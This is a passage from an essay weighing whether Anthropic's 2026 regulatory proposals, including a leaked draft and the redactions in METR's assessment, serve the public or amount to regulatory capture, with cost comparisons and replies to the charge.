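Later events strengthened this case. The leaked draft would have let labs choose and pay evaluators who had certified themselves, and would have overridden state laws that might have been stricter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

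The strongest form of the charge is that Anthropic's warnings create demand for regulation, and the company then proposes rules it can easily accept. Under those rules, the company's evaluators would depend on its goodwill, and a weak federal law would replace stronger ones. Politicians could say they had acted, and the public might stop asking for more. The company could do all this in good faith, since an executive who trusts their own company will naturally think its practices are a good model for everyone.

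The METR assessment also contains counterevidence. METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it could state its main conclusions about risk freely. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had no reason to make the cuts so prominent. Anthropic's reason for the cuts is also plausible, because publishing research methods could speed up its rivals. But that doesn't justify keeping the evidence from the government. A law could require evaluators to give regulators the full version, and could pay evaluators from a fee on all labs so that no lab chose its own evaluator.

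Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Having several evaluators makes it harder for one friendly group to cover up a problem, but it does not answer Karpf's main point, because Anthropic would still choose the evaluators.

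### Replies to the charge

The rules mostly exempt small companies. Amodei's June proposal covered only models above a threshold of computing power, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the law requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. The exemptions answer the complaint that the rules would crush start-ups, but not the complaint that they would hurt medium-sized competitors. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $600 million in annual revenue would spend about 3% of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend 0.03%.

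Anthropic's supporters can also point to its opposition to overriding state laws, which leaves it exposed to fifty legislatures. A company trying to escape regulation would avoid that. This argument was strong in 2025, when Amodei fought the proposed ban. It became much weaker in October 2026, because that month's draft is evidence of what the company was prepared to accept when it thought only a few congressional offices were reading. The November essay partly restored the argument.

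Amodei wrote in November that a company that obeys AI safety law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. This is a real concession, since companies often want compliance to protect them from lawsuits. Labs with many customers, including Anthropic, would pay the most. But Amodei was defending existing fault-based liability and did not ask for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Karpf would go further, citing Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission, which Khan used to lead, could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible.

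Amodei's last reply is that Anthropic suffered politically for supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. This is a fair point, since a company that only wanted to avoid conflict would have left the campaigning to others, as most of Anthropic's competitors did. But supporting regulation had become popular by autumn 2026, so Anthropic's recent proposals do it less political harm than its earlier ones did.

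### Judging a rule that helps its sponsor

Even if the charge of capture is correct, the rule may be worth having, as the limits on CFCs that DuPont supported were. Suppose a law on protecting model weights would cost Anthropic $50 million and a rival $150 million, because Anthropic had already done some of the work. The law would give Anthropic a $100 million advantage. If it prevented thefts that would have cost the public $1 billion on average, legislators should still pass it, and could give the rival more time to comply. They should reject it if a simpler law would prevent the same thefts without giving Anthropic the advantage.

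A rule is more likely to be self-serving if it requires only what its sponsor already does and only Congress can strengthen it later. It is also suspect if the sponsor chooses and pays the people who check compliance. The October draft had most of these features, although its provisions on security and automated research might have required Anthropic to do more. The 60–90 day wait would require more than Anthropic does now, because the company has so far promised to try a wait of only 14 days. OpenAI's limit could cost a lot or almost nothing, depending on where the labs set it and who measures it.

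Readers can also look at how a company treats a stronger bill that someone else wrote. Anthropic circulated a rival to the FRONTIER Act with weaker rules for evaluators. It could instead have asked Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's own sections on security and automated research added. When the revised draft appears, readers can check whether evaluators still certify themselves, whether states can still suspend a dangerous model, and whether the draft includes the waiting period from Amodei's November essay.
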